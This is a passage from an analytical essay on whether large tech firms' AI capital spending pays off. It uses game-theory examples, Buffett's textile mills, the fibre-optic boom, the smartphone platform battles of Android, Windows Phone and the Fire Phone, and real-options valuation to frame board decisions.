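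To put numbers on this reasoning, suppose servers cost 60 and last six years. Buying them two years too early wastes a third of their life, or 20. Buying them two years too late costs 40 in lost profit. If $p$ is the probability that the technology arrives early, buying now is better when $40p > 20(1-p)$, that is, when $p$ is above one third. Zuckerberg's conclusion can therefore hold even if he thinks early arrival is less likely than not.

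Zuckerberg's conclusion depends on the value of 40 for being ready, which depends on what rivals do. If four other companies are also ready in year three, being ready may be worth only 10, and $p$ has to be above two thirds for his conclusion to hold. He gave no figure for the cost of being late. Without one, his argument applies equally to wasting $200 billion and wasting $500 billion.

Pichai and Zuckerberg both accepted that their companies might spend too much, but thought spending too little would be worse. Neither was describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which a firm does better by spending whether or not its rival spends, and so doesn't have to compare the two risks.

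An executive's own risks may differ from the company's. Buntz notes that a chief executive who overspends along with everyone else can claim to have followed the industry, while one who waits and misses a boom has no such excuse. In the crowded market, the company earns 3 by staying out and 2 by spending, but its chief executive may be safer spending. Directors should therefore ask what the company would earn by staying out, particularly when every competitor is spending.

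### Textile mills and fibre-optic cable

*Warren Buffett's 1985 Shareholder Letter* explains why Berkshire Hathaway closed its textile business that year. Managers had often proposed new machinery to reduce costs, and each proposal looked like an immediate winner. On the usual tests, the machinery had higher expected returns than similar spending at Berkshire's very profitable sweet and newspaper businesses. But competitors were buying the same kind of machinery. Once enough of them had it, prices fell along with costs, and customers got the benefit. Buffett compares the mills to spectators at a parade who all stand on tiptoe and see no better than before.

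Burlington Industries, the largest American textile company, spent about $3 billion on capital investment between 1964 and 1985. Buffett thought its individual decisions were probably quite rational. But its split-adjusted share price ended the period only slightly higher, while consumer prices more than tripled, so each share was worth about a third as much in real terms as in 1964.

A mill can lose money this way even if its managers correctly forecast what rivals will do. Suppose a mill makes 15 a year, and a machine that costs 70 would save it 20 a year for four years. Every competitor buys the machine, and lower prices reduce the mill's revenue by 20 a year. The mill would now lose 5 a year without the machine, or make 15 a year with it, before paying for the machine. Its managers calculate that the machine is worth 20 × 4 = 80, more than the 70 it costs, and buy it.

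They have left out the option of closing. A closed mill earns nothing, which is better than losing 5 a year. Compared with closing, the machine is worth only 15 × 4 = 60, so the mill loses 10 by buying it and will lose another 10 when it buys the next one. Buffett blamed himself for not quitting sooner. By then the old investments were worth almost nothing to anyone else. Berkshire sold looms it had bought for $5,000 each in 1981 as scrap for $26 each.

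Textiles are an imperfect precedent for AI. Customers chose cloth mainly on price, the world already had too many mills, and foreign competitors paid much lower wages. Cloud companies, by contrast, have had too little capacity. But AI would resemble textiles more if several models were good enough for most work, as Jassy expects, and customers began choosing the cheapest.

The fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s is closer in one respect, because demand was growing quickly then too. Mihaljevic, a capital-cycle investor who watches how much money is entering an industry, uses it to argue against the big cloud companies' spending. High expected returns attract capital, which pays for new capacity, and the added capacity pushes returns down. Telecoms companies all planned for the same surge in internet traffic. Mihaljevic reports that about 85% of the fibre they laid was still unused in the mid-2000s,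 and that bandwidth prices fell by about 90%. People did eventually use the internet as much as the builders had hoped, but much of the profit went to companies such as Netflix that hadn't paid for the cables.

Mihaljevic's warning about AI has not come true so far, and he underestimated how quickly spending and cloud sales would grow. His precedent still shows that investors can be right about demand and lose money by investing several years too early. Servers would lose more of their value than cable during such a delay, because they wear out or become obsolete in about six years. A glut of servers should also end sooner for the same reason, since firms can stop replacing old ones.

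### When costs grow with the market

In his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, the economist John Sutton gave another reason why a growing market may not make its suppliers richer. He argued that in some industries firms choose to spend more on sunk costs as the market grows. These are costs a firm can't recover by leaving the market, such as research or advertising.

In one standard model, $N$ identical firms share a market with total sales of $S$, and each earns $S/N^2$ before sunk costs. If sales are 100 and each firm has to sink 4, the market supports five firms, since each would earn 100/25 = 4. If sales grow to 400 and the sunk cost stays at 4, it supports ten. But if customers readily switch to whichever product is best, a bigger market gives each firm more reason to outspend the others on quality. If the sunk cost rises to 16 as a result, the market still supports only five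 firms, and they keep no more after costs than they did when it was a quarter of the size.

Sutton tested the idea on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. A few firms dominated the heavily advertised industries even in the largest countries, but industries with little advertising could be much less concentrated in bigger countries.

If AI works like the heavily advertised products, AWS could reach $1 trillion of revenue and still earn an ordinary return, because its rivals would spend more too. But Jassy expects most companies to use several models, each with its own strengths in areas such as coding or speed. If so, a firm that outspends its rivals will win fewer of their customers, so it has less reason to outspend them.

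### Spending to keep a rival out

In the crowded market, a firm earns 12 if it spends and its rival holds back, so it gains by convincing the rival that it will spend regardless. Michael Spence argued in 1977 that an established firm could discourage newcomers by building spare capacity and threatening to use it. Avinash Dixit objected in 1980 that a newcomer would ignore the threat unless the established firm would still want to use the capacity after the newcomer entered.

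Suppose an incumbent earns 100 on its own. If a rival enters, the incumbent can share the market and earn 40, or start a price war and earn 45. The price war requires extra capacity that costs 20, which would leave the incumbent with 25. It will therefore share the market, so the rival enters.

Now suppose the incumbent builds the extra capacity first. It bears the cost of 20 whatever it does next, so it compares 45 from a price war with 40 from sharing the market. It would fight if a rival entered, so a rival that would lose money in a price war stays out. The incumbent then earns 100 − 20 = 80 a year instead of 40, even if the spare capacity sits idle.

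The threat fails if the incumbent would earn more by sharing the market and using the extra capacity elsewhere. If it could earn 10 by using the extra servers in another business, sharing would bring in a total of 50 and it wouldn't fight. If Alphabet can reuse surplus equipment, as Pichai says, its spending is safer but deters rivals less.

Deterrence also fails against a rival that has already sunk its own money, or that is spending to protect profits elsewhere. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have all planned more capex for 2026 than they or outside analysts expected in January, even though Alphabet's commitments are large enough to notice. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations, according to Fitzgerald. These commitments may have discouraged smaller companies from competing, but nobody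 can count the companies that stayed out. A board should assign a value to deterrence only if its managers can name a rival that has not yet committed itself and explain why it would back down.

### Why firms can't simply agree to slow down

Two firms in a dilemma could each gain 4 a year by agreeing to hold back. But US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they supply, because their customers would pay higher prices.

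Firms could in principle each hold back spending without any agreement. A firm that starts spending first gains 2 in the first year, when it earns 12 instead of 10. If its rival then starts spending and never stops, the first firm loses 4 in every later year. Spending first therefore leaves it worse off as long as rivals find out quickly and a head start doesn't last. But AI companies can sign contracts for capacity long before rivals can see a building, and some expect an early lead to be worth a great deal. The gain they expect from spending first is then much greater than 2.

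A lawsuit in September 2026 shows the legal risk of coordinating. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together for safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four paying AI subscribers sued the companies within a week, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that will reduce the value of what subscribers pay for. They don't object to any company slowing down by itself.

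In July, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, which is the pressure people in a prisoner's dilemma would feel. The subscribers also cite this statement as evidence that the coordination began months before the essay.

The companies can argue that replying to an essay in public is not an agreement, and that their purpose was safety. Firms that wanted to cut capex to raise profits would have a much weaker defence. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety, but this would not obviously cover spending plans. OpenAI's Sam Altman thought the companies could begin the work without an exemption. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that President Donald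 Trump has rejected the calls for regulation. A waiver may therefore not come soon. A board paper that sets the no-spend baseline at 10 because "the industry will come to its senses" should explain why each rival would slow down on its own.

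## Judge the odds from earlier attempts to own a platform

In the earlier build-or-rent example, building needed at least a two-thirds chance of success to break even. Managers tend to estimate such a chance from the details of their own plan, which they believe in. It is safer to start from the base rate, the share of similar attempts that succeeded, and adjust it for what is different about the new one.

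Google succeeded with its Android phone system and Chrome browser. Microsoft failed with Windows Phone, even after buying Nokia's phone business, and Amazon failed with the Fire Phone.

| | Android | Chrome | Windows Phone | Fire Phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Microsoft, later Apple, controlling phones | Browser makers sending searches to rivals | Apple and Google shutting out Microsoft's apps | No specific loss |
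| Known spending | Not published | Not published | About $7.2 billion for Nokia's phone business | Development cost not published |
| Share won | About 80% of smartphones | The largest of any browser | Under 5% in 2013 | Fewer than 140,000 phones |
| Core business afterwards | Search grew | Search grew | PC software weakened, cloud grew | Retail and cloud grew |
| In the accounts | Inside Google's totals | Inside Google's totals | $7.5 billion write-down | $170 million charge |

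### Android and Chrome

Google bought the company developing Android in 2005, two years before the iPhone went on sale. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, later testified that it had been "quite concerned about Microsoft's products", according to MacSurfer's *Eric Schmidt talks Android, search revenue in Oracle-Google IP trial*. By 2010 Google was worried about Apple. Fortune (2010) reports that Vic Gundotra, a Google executive, warned developers of a "draconian future" with one man, one phone and one carrier. Google had worried about the wrong company in 2005, but Android was worth more than a defence against Microsoft alone because it protected Google against whichever company came to control phones.

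In Above the Crowd's *The Freight Train That Is Android* (2011), the venture capitalist Bill Gurley compared Google's search business to a castle, and Android and Chrome to moats around it. Any product between Google and its users could send their searches elsewhere. The phone company Verizon had already made Microsoft's Bing the default on BlackBerry phones, and the makers of the Firefox browser could switch too, or demand a higher fee. Google responded by making phone software and browsers free. It also shared app-store revenue with phone makers and carriers, in effect paying them to use Android. Gurley concluded that "Google's aim is defensive not offensive."

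He probably overstated this. Google had set financial targets for Android in an internal presentation in 2010, according to OStatic's *Judge Claims That Google Lost Big Money on Android in 2010* (2012). One reader replied to Gurley that Android also got more people using the web, and therefore searching. But iTnews' *Judge says Google's Android lost money in 2010* reports that a judge revealed Android had lost money in every quarter of that year. Google published no separate figures for Android.

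In January 2016, a lawyer for Oracle gave larger figures, telling a court that Android had produced $31 billion of revenue and $22 billion of profit since 2008 (CNN, 2016). Oracle was suing Google over Android's use of its Java software, so it had reason to make Android look lucrative. The figures combine app sales with Google's advertising on Android phones (Mobile Marketing Magazine, *Google Has Made $31bn from Android*, 2016). Google would have sold some of those advertisements anyway, on phones running another company's software, so the $22 billion is a poor measure of what Android added.

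The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €4.34 billion for illegal practices regarding Android mobile devices* (2018) gives better evidence of how much search traffic Google could lose on a rival's platform. In 2016, Google handled more than 95% of searches on Android devices, which came with its search app, but less than 25% on Windows phones, which came with Bing. Windows phone buyers may have liked Microsoft's products more than most people did, so this comparison probably exaggerates the danger. A rival platform owner might also have sold Google the default search position, as Apple does.

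Suppose searches on these phones earn 100. With Android, Google pays 15 to phone makers and carriers and keeps 85. Without Android, Google might keep only 25 if a hostile rival owned the platform, or 65 if the owner sold it the default search position for 35. Android is worth 60 in the first case and 20 in the second, before development costs. Even for the most famous success, the estimated benefit can vary threefold depending on what would have happened otherwise.

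Google may have recovered the cost of developing Android, though it could hardly have counted on that in 2005. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that Google's app store more than covered its investment in Android, according to CMO's *Google faces €4.34 billion fine over Android browser and search engine ties*.

Chrome could protect Google even if people never installed it, because their option to switch could limit what Google would pay to remain the default search engine in other browsers. Suppose searches through another company's browser earn Google 100. If every user would accept a new default, Google would pay almost 100 to remain the default. If half would download Chrome to keep using Google, it would pay no more than 50. Chrome would then save Google up to 50 in payments before anyone switched.

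Owning Android also led to fines. Google's contracts required phone makes to install its search app and Chrome if they wanted its app store, and barred them from selling any device with an unapproved version of Android. In July 2026, the EU's highest court upheld a fine of around €4.1 billion for these practices (Court of Justice of the European Union, *the Court of Justice upholds Google’s fine of around €4.1 billion*, 2026). Three weeks later, the European Commission fined Google a further €430 million for restricting how businesses on its app store could direct customers to buy elsewhere (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

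Android may also have done less visible harm to Google's business with iPhone users. Stratechery's *Google and the Limits of Strategy* argues that favouring Android was a mistake, because Google does best when it serves everyone and Android would only ever run on some phones. It cites Apple's decision to make its own maps, although it concedes that Apple might have done so anyway.

### Windows Phone and Nokia

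Microsoft announced in September 2013 that it would buy Nokia's phone business. Engadget reports that Microsoft said it could not risk letting Apple or Google "foreclose app innovation, integration, distribution or economics". Microsoft's operating systems had once run on at least 95% of personal computing devices. With smartphones and tablets included, their share was about 30%, according to The Register's *Microsoft's Nokia plan* (2013).

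Windows Phone had less than 5% of global smartphone sales, and Nokia was its main supporter, according to GSMA's *Why Emerging Markets Hold the Key to Smartphone Success for Microsoft Nokia* (2013). Microsoft agreed to pay €5.44 billion in cash, or about $7.2 billion, for Nokia's phone business and a licence to its patents (Microsoft, 2013).

Microsoft completed the purchase in April 2014. In the year to June 2015, it sold 36.8 million Lumia smartphones and 126.8 million other phones. Microsoft's *Shareholder Letter* and the accounts published with it show $7.5 billion of phone revenue but only $701 million of gross margin, which is revenue minus the direct cost of the products. They also imply that research at the acquired business cost about $1 billion, so the business was losing money even before marketing costs.

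In July 2015, Satya Nadella told staff that Microsoft would stop trying to grow a standalone phone business. The company wrote down the business by $7.5 billion and recorded another $2.5 billion of integration and restructuring costs. A write-down, or impairment charge, reduces an asset's value in the accounts when the firm concludes that the asset is worth less than its recorded value. Microsoft had already paid the cash when it bought the business, so adding the purchase price to the write-down would count the same money twice.

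Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY15 Q4* (2015) shows that the charges caused an operating loss of $2.1 billion for the quarter. For the full year, operating income fell from $27.8 billion to $18.2 billion. Without the charges, it would have been about $28.2 billion, slightly more than the year before.

### The Fire Phone

Amazon released the Fire Phone in July 2014 to compete with the iPhone and Samsung's Galaxy phones, according to Luckerson (2014). This identifies Amazon's competitors but not what it would lose to them. Amazon did have a grievance against Apple, whose tighter payment rules had led it to remove the link to its e-book store from its iPhone app in 2011. But iPhone owners could still use the app to buy physical goods, on which Apple took no commission, so depending on Apple probably cost Amazon little compared with its sales.

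Only AT&T sold Amazon's Fire phone. By September Amazon had cut the price to 99 cents with a two-year contract (Seetharaman, *Amazon Reports $170 Million Writedown Due to Unsold 'Fire' Phones*). Amazon then took a charge of about $170 million, mostly for unsold phones and commitments to suppliers, and still had $83 million of phones in stock (Fortune, 2014). It dropped the phone after about a year, having sold fewer than 140,000, according to Tom's Guide's *Amazon's secret project just leaked*.

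The charge was more than $1,200 for every phone sold, and it excludes most of the development cost, which would already have reduced Amazon's profit. Amazon's sales rose 20% in the quarter and its operating loss grew from $25 million to $544 million, according to BuzzFeed News' *SICK BURN* (2014). The charge accounts for only about a third of the increase in the loss.

### Why Google succeeded and the others failed

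Google started work on Android before the iPhone appeared, and the first Android phone went on sale in 2008, a year after Apple's. Windows Phone arrived in 2010 and the Fire Phone in 2014. By then, Apple and Google had the same kind of lead in users and apps that had protected Windows in the 1990s. An early start isn't enough, though. Microsoft had sold phone software for years before Apple did, but had to start again when touchscreens changed what people wanted.

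Amazon tried to reduce the developer problem by using Fire OS, its own version of Android, but phones running unapproved versions of Android could not come with Google's app store. The European Commission also found that Google's contracts had stopped several large manufacturers from selling Fire OS devices. Android's success and Amazon's difficulty therefore came partly from contracts that a new platform owner could not safely copy.

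Giving Android away helped Google win over manufacturers. The investor Fred Wilson wrote in AVC's *Android (continued)* (2011) that it let them cut costs quickly while still offering a good smartphone. Google could afford this because it earned its money elsewhere. Oracle's lawyer later claimed $42 billion of revenue from three billion activated phones (Fortune (2016)), or $14 a phone. Microsoft had been netting less than $10 on each Nokia phone that ran its software, according to PhoneArena's *Microsoft’s strategic thinking in its acquisition of Nokia Devices & Services*. Revenue and net income aren't directly comparable, but the difference may help explain why Google could do without a licence fee.

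AnandTech's *Microsoft Reports FY 2015 And Q4 Results* notes that Microsoft later made Windows Phone free as well. But by then manufacturers had Android, and any that chose Windows would be relying on a competitor, since Microsoft now owned Nokia's phones.

All three companies already had popular products. Google had search and maps, Microsoft had Office, and Amazon had its shop. But a popular product helps to sell a phone only if it works better on that phone than on others. People could shop at Amazon easily on an iPhone, and Amazon would have lost sales by making that harder. Google had an advantage because manufacturers needed its apps to sell their own phones.

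These explanations overlap, and four cases are too few to show which mattered most. For example, a late entrant usually has fewer developers, so the effects of timing and developer support can't be separated here.

### What failure cost afterwards

Apple and Google allowed Microsoft's apps on their phones. By mid-2015, people had downloaded Office more than 150 million times on Apple and Android devices. Microsoft's cloud sales to businesses were also running at more than $8 billion a year, and Azure alone now brings in several times that in a quarter.

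Under the value rule, Microsoft's cloud profit offsets its failure in phones only if the phone decision changed that profit. Suppose Microsoft would have earned 50 from the cloud either way, and a successful phone would have prevented a loss of 30. The failure still cost it 30, even though total profit grew. If giving up on phones freed engineers who added 10 to cloud profit, the net cost was 20. Some effect of this kind is plausible, because Nadella said he wanted to move talent and investment to areas with more potential.

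Microsoft's fears also had some basis. Its revenue from licensing Windows to PC makers fell 15% in the year to June 2015, partly because a one-off boost the year before had ended. Total revenue then fell from $93.6 billion to $85.3 billion (Microsoft (2016)), partly because it was selling fewer phones. SlashData had predicted a slow decline if Microsoft kept competing directly with the leading platforms. It thought the alternative was for Microsoft to reinvent its business as IBM had done, and Microsoft largely did so.

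Microsoft and Amazon could recover because most of their profit came from other products. BlackBerry's maker earned its profit from the phones themselves and lost nearly all of that business to the iPhone and Android. A board should therefore be slower to dismiss a threat to the product that earns the firm's money than a threat to one of the ways customers reach it.

### How far to trust the base rate

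The estimated odds depend on which attempts are counted. Two of the four famous cases above succeeded, a rate of 50%. HP bought Palm for $1.2 billion in 2010 and stopped making its phones the next year. Mozilla's Firefox OS and Samsung's Tizen also failed as phone platforms. Including those three lowers the rate to two in seven, or 29%. Chrome was arguably an easier case, since people can install a browser on a computer they already own. Without it, the rate is one in six, or 17%. None of these rates is close to the two thirds that the firm in the build-or-rent example needed.

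The attempts weren't independent either. If a market has room for two phone platforms and Apple already has one, at most one of six challengers can succeed, however good the others are. A manager who proposes one should therefore say how many platforms the market can support and how many well-funded companies are trying to build them.

Investors also can't tell from a success rate whether the attempts were good bets. If Microsoft had a 10% chance of preventing a $100 billion loss, spending $7.2 billion was reasonable, even though the attempt would fail nine times out of ten. Similarly, Android's market share doesn't prove that it created value, because nobody knows how much search profit Google would have kept without it.

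### What carries over to AI assistants

Preinstallation will probably help AI assistants, as it helped search apps. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that people tend to stay with apps already on their phones. A firm without its own phone still has reason to worry about defaults, though new laws and court orders limit how far a platform owner can exploit them.

Switching AI assistants is much easier than switching phones. People who move from Android to an iPhone may lose apps and data and have to learn a new system, while someone can try a second AI assistant in minutes and keep the first. A late entrant therefore has a better chance than Microsoft had with phones, but whoever wins has a less secure position. If easy switching raises the chance of success from 20% to 40% but cuts the profit that success would protect from 100 to 50, the expected benefit is 20 either way.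 Switching will become harder if assistants build up years of personal history that users can't take with them.

Developers are also less tied to a single platform so far. A company that uses an AI model over the internet can often switch to another after some testing, whereas phone developers had to write and maintain an app for each system. This could change if assistants become the place where people find and pay for other firms' services, because developers would then have to support the assistants people use.

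Assistants might weaken the hold of the existing app stores. Fox Business' *Amazon developing new AI-driven smartphone years after Fire Phone flop* cites a March 2026 Reuters report that Amazon was working on an AI phone that could work without a traditional app store. Such a phone would avoid one of the Fire Phone's main weaknesses. Amazon's devices chief, Panos Panay, has since said that a new phone is "just not the goal" (Ars Technica, *Amazon devices chief says a new smartphone is “just not the goal”*, 2026).

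Google's policy of giving its platform away would be harder to repeat with an AI assistant, which uses computing power for every answer. Gurley pointed out on Above the Crowd that software like Android has no variable costs, so another user costs Google almost nothing. Suppose an operating system and an assistant each cost 500 a year to develop and have 1,000 users, and each user protects 1.5 a year of the owner's existing profit. Giving away the operating system gains the owner 1,000 a year. If the assistant also costs 2 per user a year to run, giving it away loses 1,000 a year, and each additional user adds 0.5 to the loss.

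## Price the bet and set the point at which to stop

A board can combine its estimates of the threat, the odds and the price in one calculation:

$$\text{Value of the bet} = a \times d \times (L + G) - C$$

Here $a$ is the chance that the new platform arrives, and $d$ is how much the spending raises the firm's chance of a strong position on that platform. If its position is strong, the firm avoids a loss $L$ and gains a profit $G$. $C$ is the cost of the spending. $L$, $G$ and $C$ are present values covering every future year.

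Suppose a firm could spend 80 on developing a device that may replace the phone. There is a 30% chance that people will adopt such devices, whoever makes them. If they do, the firm will lose 300 in a weak position and gain 400 in a strong one. Spending the 80 raises its chance of a strong position from 10% to 35%, an improvement of 25 percentage points. The benefit is

$$0.30 \times 0.25 \times (300 + 400) = 52.5$$

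The firm should not spend 80 to get 52.5, of which 22.5 is existing profit protected and 30 is new profit. To break even, it would need an improvement of 80 ÷ (0.30 × 700), or about 38 points.

### How much the spending changes the odds

Managers asking for money tend to talk about how likely the new platform is and how much it could hurt the firm. They may be right about both and still have a bad project, because the benefit also depends on how much the spending improves the firm's chance of a strong position. If that chance is 10% with or without the spending, the benefit is zero, even if the platform is certain to arrive and the loss would be 3,000.

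Spending on a platform can add little to a firm's chance of a strong position because the firm would do well without it. Microsoft, for example, got Office onto Apple and Android devices without owning a successful phone platform. The spending can also add little because the firm would probably fail even with it, as late entrants to phones did. Managers should therefore estimate the chance of a strong position both with and without the spending, rather than a single "probability of success".

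The improvement also can't be larger than the chance of success with the spending. Earlier attempts to own a platform succeeded between 17% and 50% of the time, depending on which ones are counted. At a success rate of 29%, even a firm that had no chance without the spending could improve its odds by only 29 percentage points, short of the 38 needed here.

A worthwhile bet can still leave the firm poorer than it is today. If the device catches on, the firm in the example has a 35% chance of gaining 400 and a 65% chance of losing 300, which is an average loss of 55. Without the spending, the average loss would be 230, so the spending is worth 175 if the device catches on.

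### Learn before spending the rest

Now suppose the firm can spend 20 to learn whether the device will catch on, and spend the other 60 only if it will. The expected cost falls to 20 + 0.30 × 60 = 38. The benefit is still 52.5, so the bet is worth 14.5. The improvement comes from not spending the 60 in the 70% of cases where the device doesn't catch on.

But rivals may sign up developers and customers while the firm is learning. If the delay cuts the improvement from 25 points to 15, the benefit falls to 0.30 × 0.15 × 700 = 31.5 and the firm loses 6.5. With these costs, staging the project pays only if the improvement stays above about 18 points.

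| Plan | Expected cost | Expected benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 80 at once | 80 | 52.5 | −27.5 |
| Spend 20, then 60 if the device is coming | 38 | 52.5 | 14.5 |
| The same, but waiting cuts the improvement to 15 points | 38 | 31.5 | −6.5 |
| Staged with no loss from waiting, but the test is wrong 20% of the time | 42.8 | 42 | −0.8 |

When waiting cuts the improvement to 15 points, the plan loses money because the information costs too much. Once the firm knew that the device was coming, spending 60 would bring a benefit of 0.15 × 700 = 105, a gain of 45. But there is only a 30% chance of finding that the device is coming, so the opportunity is worth 0.3 × 45 = 13.5 beforehand, less than the 20 it costs to find out. A cheaper test, or a rival's launch that the firm could watch for free, might make the plan worthwhile again.

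In the last line of the table, the test that costs 20 can give the wrong answer. If it is right only 80% of the time, the firm misses a fifth of the real opportunities and spends 60 on a fifth of the false ones, which is enough to wipe out the whole gain from staging. Few market trials can predict with 80% accuracy what people will be using in ten years.

The calculation also assumes that the firm ends up in either a strong or a weak position, whereas it might end up with a small share of the market that protects half of its existing profit. It also treats the 300 and the 400 as known. If both could be a third higher or lower, the staged bet is worth anything from −3 to 32.

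It also assumes that the firm's spending doesn't affect whether the device catches on. In 2015, Zuckerberg wanted Facebook's investment to make the next platform arrive sooner. In the example, helping the device arrive would be a mistake. If spending 80 at once raised the chance of arrival from 30% to 40%, the benefit would fall from 52.5 to 47, because the firm still loses 55 on average when the device arrives.

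### Real options

The right to stop after spending the 20 is a real option, which is a right, but not an obligation, to expand, delay or abandon an investment once more is known. The name comes from financial options, which give an investor the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. Stewart Myers coined the term in 1977, according to *Real Options Analysis*, and companies became seriously interested in the mid-1990s, starting with oil and gas. An oil company that owns the rights to a field can wait to see the oil price before it pays for the wells.

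In the device example, the option is worth 42, the difference between losing 27.5 and gaining 14.5. A board that assumed the firm would spend all 80 whatever happened would ignore that value and reject a good project. So an executive who defends a small, loss-making research programme as an option may have a sound argument.

An option to delay works in a similar way. Suppose a data centre costs 60 and is equally likely to be worth 100, if demand is strong, or 40, if it is weak. Building now gains the firm 10 on average. If the firm can wait a year and build only if demand is strong, it gains 40 half the time, or 20 on average, ignoring discounting, so it should wait even though building now would be profitable on average.

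### How competition reduces the value of waiting

The firm can't count on the 20 if a rival might build first. Suppose a rival would build its own data centre during the year if the firm waited, cutting the value in the good case from 100 to 70. Waiting would then gain 10 half the time, or 5 on average, so the firm should build now.

*Option Exercise Games* (Grenadier, 2002) models firms that consider what their competitors will do when choosing when to invest. In standard models, each firm decides in isolation and invests only when the expected gain is large. Grenadier found that competition "drastically erodes" the value of waiting, so firms invest when the expected gain is close to zero.

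This partly supports AI executives who say that waiting is too risky. Fear of rivals lowers the gain that a firm should demand before investing, but it doesn't make a losing investment worthwhile. In the device example, if delay cuts the improvement to 15 points, the firm should neither stage the project, which loses 6.5, nor spend everything at once, which loses 27.5.

A firm that waits also loses less to competitors if it can follow them cheaply, as Apple did by renting Google's models. A start-up with no customers would have risked much more by waiting.

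### Option arguments that can justify any loss

An executive can defend almost any loss by saying that it keeps the firm's options open. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, explain why this defense is hard to refute. An investor who holds an option on a share can look up the share's price, can't do much to change it, and has to decide by a fixed date. A team developing a headset has no market price to check, and it can change the product, try different customers or ask for another year.

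A team can show that a product works but not that it never will. If a headset misses its target for battery life, the engineers have learned only that they couldn't reach it with that budget by that date. If gamers don't buy the headset, the team can suggest that surgeons might. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure". The new uses often played no part in the original case for the project, but they become the reason to continue it.

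Suppose a team asks for 20 every year and claims a 10% chance each time of a breakthrough worth 250. The expected benefit is 25, so the board approves. If the true chance is 5%, the expected benefit is only 12.5 and each approval loses 7.5 on average. Five years without a breakthrough would be weak evidence against the team's claim, because that would happen 59% of the time if the chance were 10% and 77% of the time if it were 5%. After spending 100, a board that initially considered the two chances equally likely would be only 57% sure that the chance was 5%.

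Leaving out the end date makes a project easier to overvalue. An option's calculated value rises with the time it has left to run, as Adner and Levinthal point out, so a manager can make a project look better on paper just by allowing it more time.

They also argue that paying in instalments gives a firm valuable flexibility only if it can stop and does so when results are bad. In the device example, each time the firm carries on after a bad result costs it another 60. If the chance of carrying on after a bad result is more than about 35%, the staged bet loses money. A board should ask how often the company has stopped projects at this stage. If it never has, the company shouldn't include the value of stopping in its calculations.

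Adner and Levinthal think real options suit well-defined investments, such as a foreign factory or a licence to use an innovation, better than new technologies with many possible uses. By that standard, a vacant data-centre site is a fairly good fit because its owner either installs servers or doesn't, while a headset programme is a poor fit.

### What the firm can recover

Stopping is cheaper if the firm can reuse or sell what it has bought. Suppose the firm spends all 80 at once but can recover half if the device fails to catch on. The expected cost falls by 0.70 × 40 = 28, to 52, and the bet roughly breaks even. If it can recover only a tenth, the expected cost is still 74.4.

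| Asset | Other uses | What limits recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre buildings, power and networks | Later servers, or another tenant | The location, and the cost of standing empty |
| AI servers | Advertising, recommendations, sale of computing power | Newer chips, and a possible glut |
| Headset designs and factory tooling | Few outside similar devices | People may not want the devices |
| Long purchase commitments | Whatever the contract lets the firm resell | The firm has to pay even if it stops |

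Zuckerberg made this argument for Meta's servers in October 2025, on the company's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). He said that if very advanced AI took longer to arrive than Meta hoped, the company would use the spare computing power to improve its recommendations and advertising, which could profitably use far more than they were getting. Meta could also sell capacity, he said, because outside companies were asking for it almost every week. In the worst case, Meta would "have just prebuilt for a couple of years", bear "some loss and depreciation" and slow new construction until it needed the capacity it already had.

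Nine months later, Meta was preparing to use one of these fallbacks. *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the company was building a cloud business, which might sell raw computing power or access to AI models running on its servers. Meta's shares rose 9% on the news (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services*). On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said the company was getting many offers for its capacity "at a significant premium over what we paid for it".

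These offers show that the servers had other buyers in July 2026, but they are a poor guide to what Meta would recover if its bet failed. Computing power was scarce at the time, and Meta was still buying it from other companies. Meta would most need to sell if demand for AI disappointed, and then Amazon, Google and Microsoft would probably have spare servers too. If a glut cut the recoverable share from a half to a quarter, the firm in the example would lose 13.5 instead of breaking even.

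Using spare servers for advertising protects Meta better, because it doesn't depend on what outsiders will pay. But each added server probably helps less, because the first ones go to the most useful improvements. Nobody outside the company can tell how many more Meta could use before the gain from adding another fell below the cost of running it.

Time also reduces what a firm can recover. In *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026) compare AI servers to expensive factory machinery that loses value quickly and can't be allowed to stand idle. They are researchers at Microsoft, which has the same problem. A large cloud company can move its servers between developing models, answering users' requests and renting them out by the hour. But chipmakers design each generation for the leading AI models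 of its day, so a server left idle for two years may be badly suited to the models in use by then.

That is a reason to buy the long-lived assets first. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, told investors in July 2026 that the company wanted as much capacity as possible in 2026 and 2027. For 2028 and beyond, it was preparing buildings and networks but putting off decisions about servers until it could see what it needed. This resembles the staged example, with the buildings as the 20 and the servers as the 60. One difference is that Meta learns nothing about demand from the buildings themselves and has to learn it from how people use AI in the meantime.

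Meta could recover much less of its spending on headsets than on servers. It could sell a server to almost any AI company, but custom lenses and the moulds for a headset's casing are useful only to someone making a similar headset. Meta can move the engineers and next year's budget to other work. In October 2026 it said it would shift investment from Reality Labs to AI, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Shifting investment limits further losses but doesn't recover the money already spent.

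### Contracts that remove the option

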